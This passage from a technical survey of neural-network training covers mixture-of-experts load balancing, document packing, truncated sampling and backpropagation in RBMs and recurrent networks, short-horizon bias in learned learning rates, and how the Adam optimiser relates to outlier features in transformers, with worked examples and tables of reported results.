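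The effect also depends on when training switches between local and whole-batch counts. In the 100,000-step runs, switching from local to whole-batch counts after 10,000 steps gave a perplexity of 7.283, which recovered only 54% of the difference between using local and whole-batch counts throughout. Switching after 50,000 steps recovered 33%. Switching from whole-batch to local counts halfway through removed nearly all the benefit. Routers appear to settle early, so correcting the loss late in training does not undo the local version's earlier effects.

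The experts also became more specialised with whole-batch counts. With local counts, each expert's share of tokens was almost the same across domains, and none received more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens. Many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens when the counts covered the whole batch. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were among the busiest for code.

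In the largest model, whole-batch counts raised the time per training step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, or 5.8%. Communication added only about one percentage point. Most of the rest came from devices waiting for busy experts, because the new loss no longer forces an even load within each micro-batch. Adding back a local loss with 1% of the weight cut the time to 1.59 seconds but raised perplexity from 5.779 to 5.795.

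### Balancing without a loss

Another method, which its developers published in 2024 and DeepSeek used in its V3 model, adjusts the router without an additional loss. It adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when choosing experts, but leaves the bias out when weighting their outputs. After each step,

bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ · sign(1/N − fᵢ),

where γ is a small constant. An underused expert gains a little in the next selection, and an overused one loses a little. No balancing gradient reaches the router's weights.

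This method avoids the loss but still needs fᵢ, so it can have the same grouping problem. When Qiu and colleagues used it with counts from four sequences, perplexity was 8.521, the worst result for that model and amount of training. With counts from 512 sequences, it was 8.080, close to the 8.038 obtained with the whole-batch loss.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva argued in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (May 2026) that the balancing loss also distorts the router. For each token, the text-prediction loss updates the router vectors and input weights of only the selected experts, and moves both along the token's hidden state. A router vector and its expert therefore come to reflect the same tokens. But the balancing loss uses the probabilities of all experts, so each token moves every router vector along that token's hidden state.

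Two billion-parameter models started from the same weights and trained on about 50 billion tokens, one with a balancing loss and one with bias adjustments. In the three layers measured, the average cosine between different router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias adjustments. Averaged over those layers, the loss made the vectors nearly three times as similar.

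The explanation that Ahrac and colleagues give is that all the router vectors absorb the average hidden state. The formula only partly supports this. For one token, the balancing gradient moves the vector of expert j by an amount proportional to

pⱼ (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ),

where pⱼ is the token's probability for that expert. These amounts add up to zero over the experts, so some vectors move one way along x and others move the opposite way. As with the output embeddings of language models, plain gradient steps cannot shift the average vector, but Adam can, and these models used AdamW, a variant of it.

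The run with the balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which the other run lacked. The z-loss penalises the square of log Σ exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the score of expert i. When all 64 scores are near zero, this logarithm is about 4.16, and the z-loss lowers every score. The router can do this by giving all its vectors a shared component, much as SGNS may use a shared direction to produce a negative constant. The z-loss could therefore explain some or most of the similarity. A run with the balancing loss but without the z-loss would separate the two effects. There was also only one run of each kind. The experiment compared having a balancing loss with having none, so it does not measure the effect of local counts.

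Quality differed little in this experiment, with a perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, of 20.54 with the losses and 20.40 with the biases. The busiest expert received 53% more tokens than average with the losses, but 8% more with the biases. Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the learned router vectors with running averages of the hidden states that each expert had received. This reduced the overload to 4% but raised the perplexity to 21.01. A router's learned weights thus seem to consist largely of such averages, plus some information that improves predictions.

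Ahrac and colleagues write that the balancing loss "breaks" the link between routers and experts, but their tests of released models support a weaker claim. OLMoE, an open model, was trained with both the balancing loss and the z-loss. In all 16 of its layers, the experts the router selected still responded more strongly to a token than the others did. The difference was larger on average than in the other two models they tested, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek. The models differ in many respects, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss, but the OLMoE results show that the link can remain when a model is trained with it.

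### Do experts specialise in subjects?

The case for whole-batch balancing partly rests on the idea that experts should specialise in subjects such as code or law. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) question that idea in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. They confirmed this in five trained models and conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, and that the router only reflects that arrangement.

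The resulting patterns often don't match human categories. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. The experts that a prompt activated did not predict which ones the model used while writing its answer. In the deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects sometimes activated nearly the same experts.

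*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) takes a similar position, citing analyses in which single experts served several unrelated functions and routing matched human subject areas only weakly. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) adds that existing measures of specialisation on real text are hard to interpret, and that results from artificial data with known categories may not carry over to language.

These objections weaken the claim that whole-batch balancing makes experts interpretable. Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation mainly by how often each domain used each expert, and acknowledge that they did not validate it more rigorously. An expert that receives 20% of mathematics tokens may be responding to digits, layout or sentence structure. The objections do not affect the perplexity results, which do not depend on the experts' roles. They also do not account for the difference in routing,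 because both models were tested on the same data and differed only in how training counted tokens.

Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the January 2025 result. They write each hidden state as a shared part μ plus an individual part, and prove for a simplified loss that balancing makes every expert's score depend on μ in the same way, so μ does not affect which experts the router chooses. In a small micro-batch, μ includes whatever the few texts have in common, such as being code. Balancing one small micro-batch after another would therefore train the router to ignore the subject of the text. The proof assumes small scores, and they did not train models to test this explanation.

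Mixtral is an early open mixture of experts whose experts specialise little by subject. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to local balancing, while Wang and colleagues think it probably came from building the experts out of copies of an existing model. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing released models cannot show which is right, because Mixtral differs from later models in many ways. The controlled runs are stronger evidence because they changed only the counts.

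Some experts do appear to help with particular subjects. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. They looked for experts that were selected at least 30 percentage points more often on school mathematics than on general instructions, and found them mostly in the middle layers of one model. Raising the router's scores for such experts while the models worked on visual problems improved results by up to 3.17%. This is better evidence of what the experts do than selection rates alone, but it does not show that they handle only mathematics. An expert can help with a subject while its selection still follows the geometry of the hidden states, so these results and those of Wang and colleagues can both be right.

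### Packing unrelated documents into one sequence

Language models usually train on sequences of a fixed length, such as the 4,096 tokens that Qiu and colleagues used. A 400-token document would leave about 90% of such a sequence empty. Engineers therefore pack documents one after another, with a marker between them, and cut the resulting stream into sequences of the required length. The exact method, which packing approximates, would process each document whole and by itself.

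Suppose that documents of 1,000, 2,500 and 1,500 tokens are placed one after another in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Only the first 596 tokens of the last document fit into the first sequence, and the other 904 go into the next one. The model then has to predict those 904 tokens without seeing how the document began. This truncation may remove a name or a definition that the later text depends on, so training rewards the model for guessing details that the visible text does not support. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding et al., 2024) proposed cutting only documents longer than a whole sequence and arranging the rest to fill sequences with little wasted space. It reported better reading comprehension and fewer unsupported statements.

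Packing also causes cross-document attention, because attention normally relates each token to all earlier tokens in its sequence, including those from other documents. In the example, about 55% of the token pairs that attention compares combine tokens from different documents. A document mask blocks these pairs, so each token can use only earlier tokens from its own document. The mask does not restore text lost through truncation.

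An unrelated document contains little information about the next token, so masking it should improve prediction. But models trained without the mask may get better at finding relevant passages among irrelevant ones, which could help with tasks such as summarising.

Any benefit of cross-document attention also depends on which documents are neighbours. In *In-Context Pretraining*, Shi and colleagues (2023) let the model attend across documents but placed related ones next to each other. They used a search model to find similar documents, then ordered the collection so that each document appeared once and usually followed a related one. Earlier documents then contained information that helped to predict later ones, so training rewarded the use of distant text. Compared with ordinary packing, they reported average gains of 8% on learning from examples in the prompt and 15% on reading comprehension.

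These gains do not show that cross-document attention is better than masking when the neighbouring documents are random. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from attention, because reordering the documents also changes which texts appear together in a batch. Training on the related ordering with and without a mask would separate the two effects. Developers still make different choices, and one team deliberately kept cross-document attention in a multilingual model released in 2025.

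## What does a model learn when a long computation is cut short?

Training methods cut calculations short when the exact gradient would require thousands of random sampling steps or tracing an error back through thousands of earlier steps. Stopping early biases the gradient, and what the model learns can then depend on the stopping point. Energy-based models, which learn to generate data, are a clear example.

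### Energy-based models and the restricted Boltzmann machine

An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy E(x), to every possible example x and gives examples with low energy a high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible examples. It plays the same role as the softmax denominator, but here the sum is over all possible images instead of the words in a vocabulary.

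A restricted Boltzmann machine is a simple energy-based model with two layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The visible units v hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units h represent patterns among them. Weights connect every visible unit to every hidden unit, but no weights connect units in the same layer. The energy is

E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢ wᵢₐ hₐ − Σ bᵢ vᵢ − Σ cₐ hₐ,

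where b and c are adjustable constants for the individual units. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on.

The gradient of the log-likelihood for one weight has two terms:

⟨vᵢ hₐ⟩ in the data − ⟨vᵢ hₐ⟩ in the model.

The first term is how often both units are on when the visible units hold training images. The second is how often both are on when the model generates its own examples. If the first is 30% and the second is 50%, training lowers the weight between the two units.

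The first term is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent once the image is fixed. The second is an average over everything the model could generate. With 500 hidden units, an exact calculation would sum over about 10¹⁵⁰ hidden states, so practitioners estimate the average by Gibbs sampling. This procedure draws all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats. After enough steps, the chain of samples reaches equilibrium, meaning that its samples follow the model's distribution regardless of where the chain started.

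The number of steps needed, called the mixing time, tends to grow during training. Fisher (2022), in *Can RBMs be trained with zero step contrastive divergence?*, points out that the same energy function stores the patterns and determines how fast sampling moves between them. As training lowers the energy around typical images, a chain takes longer to move from one kind of image to another.

### What contrastive divergence follows

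Contrastive divergence with k steps (CD-k) starts each chain at a training image, which should already resemble a good model's samples, and stops after k steps, where k is usually between 1 and 100. Persistent contrastive divergence (PCD-k) instead continues each chain from where it stopped at the previous update, because the weights have changed only slightly since then. A third method starts every chain from random pixels.

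Accounts differ on what CD-k minimises. Let p₀ be the distribution of the data, p_k the distribution after k sampling steps, and p the model's own distribution. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, write that CD-k really minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p₀‖p_k). They also cite an argument that it roughly minimises

KL(p₀‖p) − KL(p_k‖p),

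apart from a term that its proponents consider small.

The second account is closer, as the update for a single weight shows. Reducing KL(p₀‖p) changes the weight by ⟨vh⟩ under p₀ minus ⟨vh⟩ under p. Increasing KL(p_k‖p), with p_k held fixed, changes it by ⟨vh⟩ under p minus ⟨vh⟩ under p_k. Adding the two cancels the average under p, which is the one that takes so long to compute, and leaves

⟨vh⟩ under p₀ − ⟨vh⟩ under p_k.

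This is exactly the CD-k update. But p_k changes with the model's weights, because they determine the sampling steps that produce it. CD-k ignores this dependence, so it only approximates the gradient of the difference. It also does not follow the gradient of KL(p₀‖p_k), which would require differentiating through the sampling steps. If the model can reproduce the data exactly, all these descriptions share that solution, because sampling then leaves the data distribution unchanged. Otherwise, they can lead to different weights.

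### How the number of steps becomes part of the model

Suppose sampling begins from random starts, and a particular pixel is on in 70% of the training images but in 50% of the starts. Suppose also that the starting point's influence halves every ten sampling steps. After ten steps, the share of samples with the pixel on is halfway between 50% and the model's equilibrium share. Training adjusts the weights until the ten-step samples match the data at 70%, which requires an equilibrium share of 90%. The trained model therefore matches the data only when it is sampled for ten steps. With longer sampling, the share rises to 80% after 20 steps, 85% after 30 and eventually 90%.

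In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) found this pattern in machines trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each machine had 500 hidden units and was trained for about 200,000 updates. The researchers then generated digits from random pixels and compared three machines trained with ten sampling steps per update.

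| Start of each chain in training | Estimated likelihood of the data | Digits generated from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (CD-10) | High | None, even after 100,000 steps |
| End of the previous chain (PCD-10) | Very high, comparable to training with 10,000 steps | Good only after very long sampling |
| Random pixels | Poor | Good after 10 steps, with too many 1s later |

A model with high likelihood therefore could not always generate usable images. CD-10 had only sampled near training images, so the model learned little about how to reach them from random pixels. Decelle and Furtlehner had described the same weakness in the method, which can estimate probabilities very poorly far from the data.

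With random starts, the best samples came after about k steps for every k tested, from 10 to 10,000. Decelle and colleagues measured quality in several ways, including the correlations between pixels and the similarity of each generated digit to its nearest neighbours. In machines whose chains had stopped before equilibrium, quality fell when sampling continued past k. The model also began to assign its own samples a higher likelihood than real digits. The pixel example would lead us to expect this, because longer sampling approaches an equilibrium more extreme than the data.

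The side effect appeared only once the mixing time exceeded k, which happened after roughly 1,000 updates with k = 10, 10,000 updates with k = 500 and 100,000 updates with k = 10,000. A fixed number of steps can therefore be accurate early in training but too short later. Even the machine trained with 10,000 steps, the closest thing to an exact reference, showed signs of the effect by the end. An accidental difference between runs is unlikely to explain the effect, because the best sampling time matched k across six values of k and other datasets showed similar behaviour.

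Whether this needs fixing depends on what the model is for. On MNIST, persistent chains needed about 1,000 steps per update for their samples to begin to match the best ones from the machine trained with ten steps from random starts. Someone who only wants images can therefore train with few steps and sample for the same number of steps. But scientists also use these machines to estimate the distribution behind data such as protein sequences. This requires the equilibrium to be right, so k, the number of steps per update, must exceed the mixing time throughout training.

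Fisher tried removing the sampling steps from training altogether. The method drew rough images in a single pass, using the averages and correlations of the training pixels, and used these images directly for the second term of the gradient. The resulting machine reconstructed digits faithfully but generated only mediocre new ones. Its samples started out noisy and became more digit-like with further Gibbs steps, even though it was trained without them.

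### Short runs in neural energy models

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, deliberately used short runs with a neural network as the energy function. Their sampler started from random noise and repeatedly changed the image x by

x ← x + (Δ/2) f′(x) + √Δ × noise,

where f is the negative energy, f′ its slope and Δ the step size. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds some randomness. Training always used the same number of steps, K, and treated the results as if they were samples from the model.

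Nijkamp and colleagues describe what this procedure learns as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". They therefore stop treating the energy function as defining a probability density and keep the K-step sampler as an image generator. They justify this by arguing that training, if it converges, makes certain averages over the K-step samples equal to the same averages over the data. For a model that weights a fixed set of image features, these are the average values of the features. In the pixel example, the ten-step samples have the correct 70% share even though the equilibrium share is 90%. Matching averages is weaker than matching the whole distribution, because many distributions have the same averages.

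With very short runs, there may be no solution. If the pixel were on in 80% of the training images, the equilibrium share would have to be 110%. Nijkamp and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to the training images, which makes them easier to match. Shorter runs needed more noise and produced steeper energy functions. The average slope along the sampling path was 0.49 with 100 steps and 7.78 with five.

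They report that image quality fell as K decreased, but they changed the noise at the same time. They also tested noise separately, with K fixed at 100, which allows a comparison at equal noise levels. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This score uses an image classifier's features to compare the generated and real images, and lower is better.

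| Noise added to the training images | Shorter run | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 182.5 (10 steps) | 132.5 |
| 0.05 | 92.1 (25 steps) | 83.2 |
| 0.04 | 68.3 (50 steps) | 65.7 |
| 0.03 | 65.4 (75 steps) | 63.8 |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 at the same noise level improved the score by 50 points. Reducing the noise from 0.10 to 0.03 improved it by another 69 points. More than half of the apparent benefit of longer runs therefore came from the cleaner training images, although the longer runs helped make those images feasible. Sampling beyond 50 steps made little difference.

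The short-run generator was competitive with two early neural image generators. On photographs of faces, a larger version scored 23.0, where lower is better, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, a generative adversarial network, and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder.

Stopping early also had the useful side effect that each noise image led to a particular picture, because the output of a short chain still depends on its starting point, unlike that of a chain run to equilibrium. Nijkamp and colleagues could blend two noise images to get a smooth transition between two faces, or search for the noise that would reproduce a given photograph. They still wanted to learn energy functions that define a valid density, and hoped that short runs might help.

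### When truncation reverses the gradient

Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one step at a time and pass a hidden state, a vector summarising the earlier steps, to the next step. A weight can therefore affect the loss many steps later. Backpropagation through time computes this effect by going through the sequence in reverse, which requires storing intermediate results from every step. Truncated backpropagation through time cuts the sequence into blocks and stops the backward pass at the start of each block. The hidden state usually still passes from one block to the next, but the gradient does not pass back.

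Suppose that a small change to a weight raises the loss by 1 now and lowers it by 0.3 at each of the next ten steps. The full gradient accounts for all ten reductions, which total 3, so it shows a net reduction of 2. If the calculation stops after three of those steps, it includes a reduction of only 0.9, and the change appears to raise the loss by 0.1. Training would then move the weight in the wrong direction. Stopping after four steps gives the correct sign, but a net reduction of 0.2 instead of 2.

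In *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization*, Tallec and Ollivier (2017) tested this kind of reversal on a row of 23 units. At every step, each unit keeps half its value and receives half the value of the unit to its right. The first 10 units then each gain an adjustable number θ, and the other 13 each lose θ. The goal is to bring the first unit's value to 1. Raising θ increases that value at first, but lowers it once the influence of the other 13 units arrives. The first unit eventually settles at 2 × (10 − 13) × θ, or −6θ, so the correct θ is −1/6.

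Truncated training converged on this task only when it covered at least 200 steps, though influence from the far end starts to arrive after only about 23. Part of the delay comes from the units passing on only half their value at a time. Tracing every loss back about 40 steps would be enough to get the sign right. But when training cuts the sequence into blocks, losses near the start of a block are traced back only a few steps, which captures only the positive effect. The total effect over a block of L steps is proportional to 658 − 6L, which has the wrong sign until L reaches 110. This calculation fits a second set of experiments on the same task, in which training diverged with blocks of 10 and 100 steps and converged with blocks of 200.

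### Removing the bias and paying in noise

There has long been an exact method that doesn't require going backwards through the sequence. It keeps a running record of how every weight has affected every unit of the hidden state, but this record is too large for most networks. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, so the record would contain a billion numbers.

Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization (UORO) compresses the record into two vectors by using random signs. Suppose the record is the sum of two products, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. If s₁ and s₂ are each randomly +1 or −1, then

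(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂)(s₁w₁ + s₂w₂) = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + s₁s₂(v₁w₂ + v₂w₁).

The last term is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero and the compressed record is correct on average. But any single estimate is noisy, so UORO needs smaller learning rates, and it can fail if the learning rate does not decrease during training. Tallec and Ollivier say it requires about as much computation as truncated backpropagation.

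UORO converged on the row of 23 units. Another test used sequences with a random number of a's, up to 32, followed by the same number of b's. A perfect predictor would need 0.14 bits per character, and one that ignored the fact that the counts match would need 0.28. The table compares two common recurrent architectures, the LSTM and the GRU, after training.

| Training method | LSTM, bits per character | GRU, bits per character |
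|---|---|---|
| UORO | 0.147 | 0.155 |
| Truncation after 1 step | 0.178 | 0.231 |
| Truncation after 2 steps | 0.149 | 0.285 |
| Truncation after 16 steps | 0.144 | 0.207 |

Truncation after 16 steps worked slightly better than UORO for the LSTM but clearly worse for the GRU. A network trained with a biased gradient can sometimes still learn long patterns, because the hidden state can carry information across the cut. Tallec and Ollivier acknowledge that their decreasing learning rates favoured UORO. In a test that required copying characters between brackets, the network trained with truncation after four steps learned faster at first, but UORO did better in the end, as unbiased gradients did in the simulated training described earlier.

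*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) proposes a different remedy, ARTBP, which cuts the sequence at random points. If the chance of a cut at a given step is c, the method multiplies every backward signal that passes that step by 1/(1 − c). With c = 0.1, a signal has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps, and the method multiplies it by 2.87 if it does, so its average contribution is correct. A signal survives 50 steps only about once in 194 times, but then counts 194 times as much, so the noise can be severe. To limit the noise, ARTBP makes a cut less likely the longer the current block has lasted.

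On the row of 23 units, all five ARTBP runs converged with blocks averaging only 16 steps. Fixed blocks of 200 steps converged faster, because ARTBP adds noise to a task that has none. On a more realistic task, predicting the characters of English text from the Penn Treebank, ARTBP reached 1.40 bits per character and ordinary truncation 1.43, both with blocks averaging 50 steps. Ordinary truncation fitted the training text better, so ARTBP's small gain on new text may come from its noise discouraging memorisation rather than from a more accurate gradient. Both results were worse than earlier published results for similar networks, which ranged from 1.26 to 1.38.

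### Choosing how much bias to accept

Truncation can also leave a bias in the gradient but keep it within a known limit. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, define the relative bias δ as the size of the error divided by the size of the true gradient. They prove that training still converges if δ stays below 1 and some standard conditions hold, but their bound on the remaining squared gradient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δ).

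In the earlier example, where the full benefit is 2, the bound behaves as follows.

| Steps included | Estimated benefit | Relative bias δ | Factor 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.05 | No guarantee |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

The bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so compensating for a factor of 10 could take 100 times as many updates. That would cancel the savings from truncating after four steps.

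Aicher and colleagues periodically trace the gradient back over a long window, estimate how fast it fades, and choose the shortest truncation that keeps δ below a limit. They also trace every loss back at least the chosen number of steps, including losses near the start of a block, which would otherwise be cut off sooner. Running the long trace only once per pass through the data adds little computation.

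They tested the method on an LSTM that had to read ten symbols and then repeat them. The network failed with truncation after 5 steps, and with truncation after 30 it learned much more slowly than with shorter settings that still covered the ten symbols. The adaptive method did at least as well as the best fixed length. It started with short truncations, because an untrained network has little memory for the gradient to follow, and lengthened them as the network learned. On two language-modelling datasets it was competitive with the best fixed length, so its main advantage there was avoiding the trial and error of finding that length.

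The guarantee depends on the gradient fading at a steady rate beyond some distance. For networks with large hidden states and no regularisation (penalties or random disruptions that limit overfitting), the estimated gradient often barely faded, so the method required impractically long truncations. Aicher and colleagues traced this to a few directions of the hidden state in which the gradient faded slowly, and suspected that these directions often had little effect on the weights. They proposed a different measure of distance but did not test it.

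### Short horizons in learned learning rates

Researchers have also tried to learn the settings of training, such as the learning rate, which scales each update. A program trains a network for some number of steps, measures the loss, adjusts the learning rate to reduce that loss, and starts again. This can take thousands of runs, so each run usually covers only a small part of a normal training schedule.

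*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short runs favour learning rates that are too low. Consider a loss with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. With a learning rate of 1, noisy gradients keep the weights jittering in the steep direction. Lowering the rate to 0.1 removes about 95% of the variance of that jitter within a few dozen steps, so the loss soon falls. But it also slows progress in the flat direction, where 78% of the initial distance remains after 250 steps, compared with 8% at the higher rate. The better strategy is to keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it near the end.

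Wu and colleagues compared ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) on an artificial loss with 1,000 directions. Choosing the best values for the next step alone, at every step, gave a final loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, which was worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed values. A schedule optimised for the whole run gave 4.25.

This bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the step-by-step choice matched the optimised schedule. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for training without momentum, the step-by-step choice is optimal when the curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

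They found the same problem when training a small network on MNIST. They optimised the learning-rate schedule for runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then used each schedule to train the network for 20,000 steps. The 100-step schedule ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the 20,000-step one. Classification errors differed less, though the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

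Wu and colleagues calculated unbiased gradients for the short runs and gave the optimiser enough time to find good settings. The error arose because the short run was the wrong objective, so a better optimiser would only fit that objective more closely. Truncated backpropagation goes wrong for a different reason, since it has the right objective but a biased estimate of the gradient.

When Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, the rate soon fell so low that progress nearly stopped. When they used the same batch for all five steps, the look-ahead no longer included the noise of real training, which made the rate so high that training was unstable. They suggested larger batches, less noisy gradient estimates or optimisers that even out the curvature, but left open whether existing methods could do this well enough. Short horizons cause no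 such bias when the real task is equally short, as in few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples.

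## How do cheaper weight updates mark the trained model?

After a training procedure computes a gradient, an optimiser turns it into changes to the weights. An optimiser that accounted for how all the weights interact would need a table with an entry for every pair of them. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its table would have about 281 trillion entries. Adam avoids the table by rescaling each weight separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by training only a small addition to each matrix. Both shortcuts seem to leave patterns in the trained model that methods using more compute or memory mostly avoid.

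### Why the choice of axes matters to Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient. It changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so m/√v is either 1 or −1. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), Adam moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). (The minus sign reverses every step in this example, so the directions leave it out.)

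If we rotate the axes for the same two weights by 45 degrees, one axis lies along (1, 1) and the other along (−1, 1). The gradient's components on these axes are 2.83 and −1.41. Adam replaces them with 1 and −1, which gives a step along (1, 0) in the original axes, so the second weight no longer moves. Plain gradient descent follows (3, 1) with either set of axes. An optimiser that rescaled with the full table of interactions would do the same, because the table rotates along with the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes because Adam keeps only one scale per weight.

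The hidden state of a transformer, which passes from layer to layer, has no natural axes. Each layer reads it through one weight matrix and adds its result through another, so rotating the hidden state and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged. In the Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reasoned that a strong feature should therefore spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

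### Outlier features and kurtosis

Trained transformers instead have outlier features, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest of the layer. They are in the same few positions whatever the text. Researchers measure them by kurtosis,

κ = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²,

where x runs over the coordinates of one hidden state and μ is their mean. Bell-shaped values have a kurtosis of 3. If 999 of 1,000 coordinates are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 30, the kurtosis is about 225. A rotation that spreads the 30 evenly puts only 0.95 in each coordinate, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

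Outliers make later quantization harder because a simple 8-bit format must spread its 255 levels to cover the largest value. If the largest value is 30, the levels are 0.24 apart. About two thirds of the other coordinates lie between −1 and 1, where there are only nine levels.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of outlier coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per hidden state, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers. They first suspected layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state and has a separate adjustable scale for each coordinate. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that has one scale for all coordinates. They then suspected floating-point rounding, but rotating the finished model changed its loss by less than the usual difference between random starts.

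The most informative test by Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the layers during training. The models predicted text as well as before, and the kurtosis of the hidden state was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes in which the layers did their calculations. When every layer had a different rotation, only small traces remained. The model therefore doesn't need outliers, which seem to build up when many layers use the same axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates separately, but they did not train with another optimiser.

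### Changing the optimiser

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style models. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which draws a fixed random rotation Q for each group of weights. At every step, OrthoAdam rotates the gradient by Q, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. It still ignores interactions between weights, but its axes no longer match those of the hidden state.

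| Optimiser | Relative training length | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 8 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 8 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Kaul and colleagues blame Adam's running averages of both the gradient and its square, but their results point more narrowly to the square. Training using SGD with momentum, which also averages the gradient, gave a kurtosis of only 5. Training with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's update using the squared gradient but doesn't average the gradient itself, gave a kurtosis of 70. The SGD runs needed eight times as much training as the Adam run, so the optimiser wasn't the only difference between them. OrthoAdam is the better test because it trained for the same number of steps as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity.

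All five of these models had two other changes, and OrthoAdam needed both. One was a normalisation layer with a single scale for all coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own scale again, kurtosis with OrthoAdam rose to 188 with one common type of normalisation and 381 with another. Separate scales make the model itself treat coordinates differently, so rotating the gradients cannot make the coordinates interchangeable.

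The other change was to attention. A model's attention weights for each token must sum to one, so even when nothing is relevant to an attention unit, its weight has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token, where the largest outliers also occur. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax, a change they call softmax-1, so that the weights can sum to less than one. The table shows longer runs with models of the same size, with kurtosis averaged over the layers.

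| Optimiser and attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

In these models, softmax-1 mainly reduced the outliers at the first token, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced those at later tokens. In a model built like Llama 2, however, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of later tokens at 169.5, compared with 170.0 for Adam, and only the combination reduced it substantially, to 6.9. Adam is therefore one of several causes, and removing it can make almost no difference while another remains. With both changes, a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters had a kurtosis of 3.0 instead of 351.9 and a perplexity of 13.3 instead of 13.4.

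He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested optimisers that take some interactions between weights into account. SOAP, for example, uses the gradients to estimate which combinations of weights vary together, rotates to those axes, and runs AdamW there, which requires more computation per step than AdamW alone. They trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens, with the same learning rate and ε for SOAP and AdamW. Their version of kurtosis averages over inputs first and has a minimum of 1, so its values are not comparable with those above.

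| Transformer block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| With gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| Without standard normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

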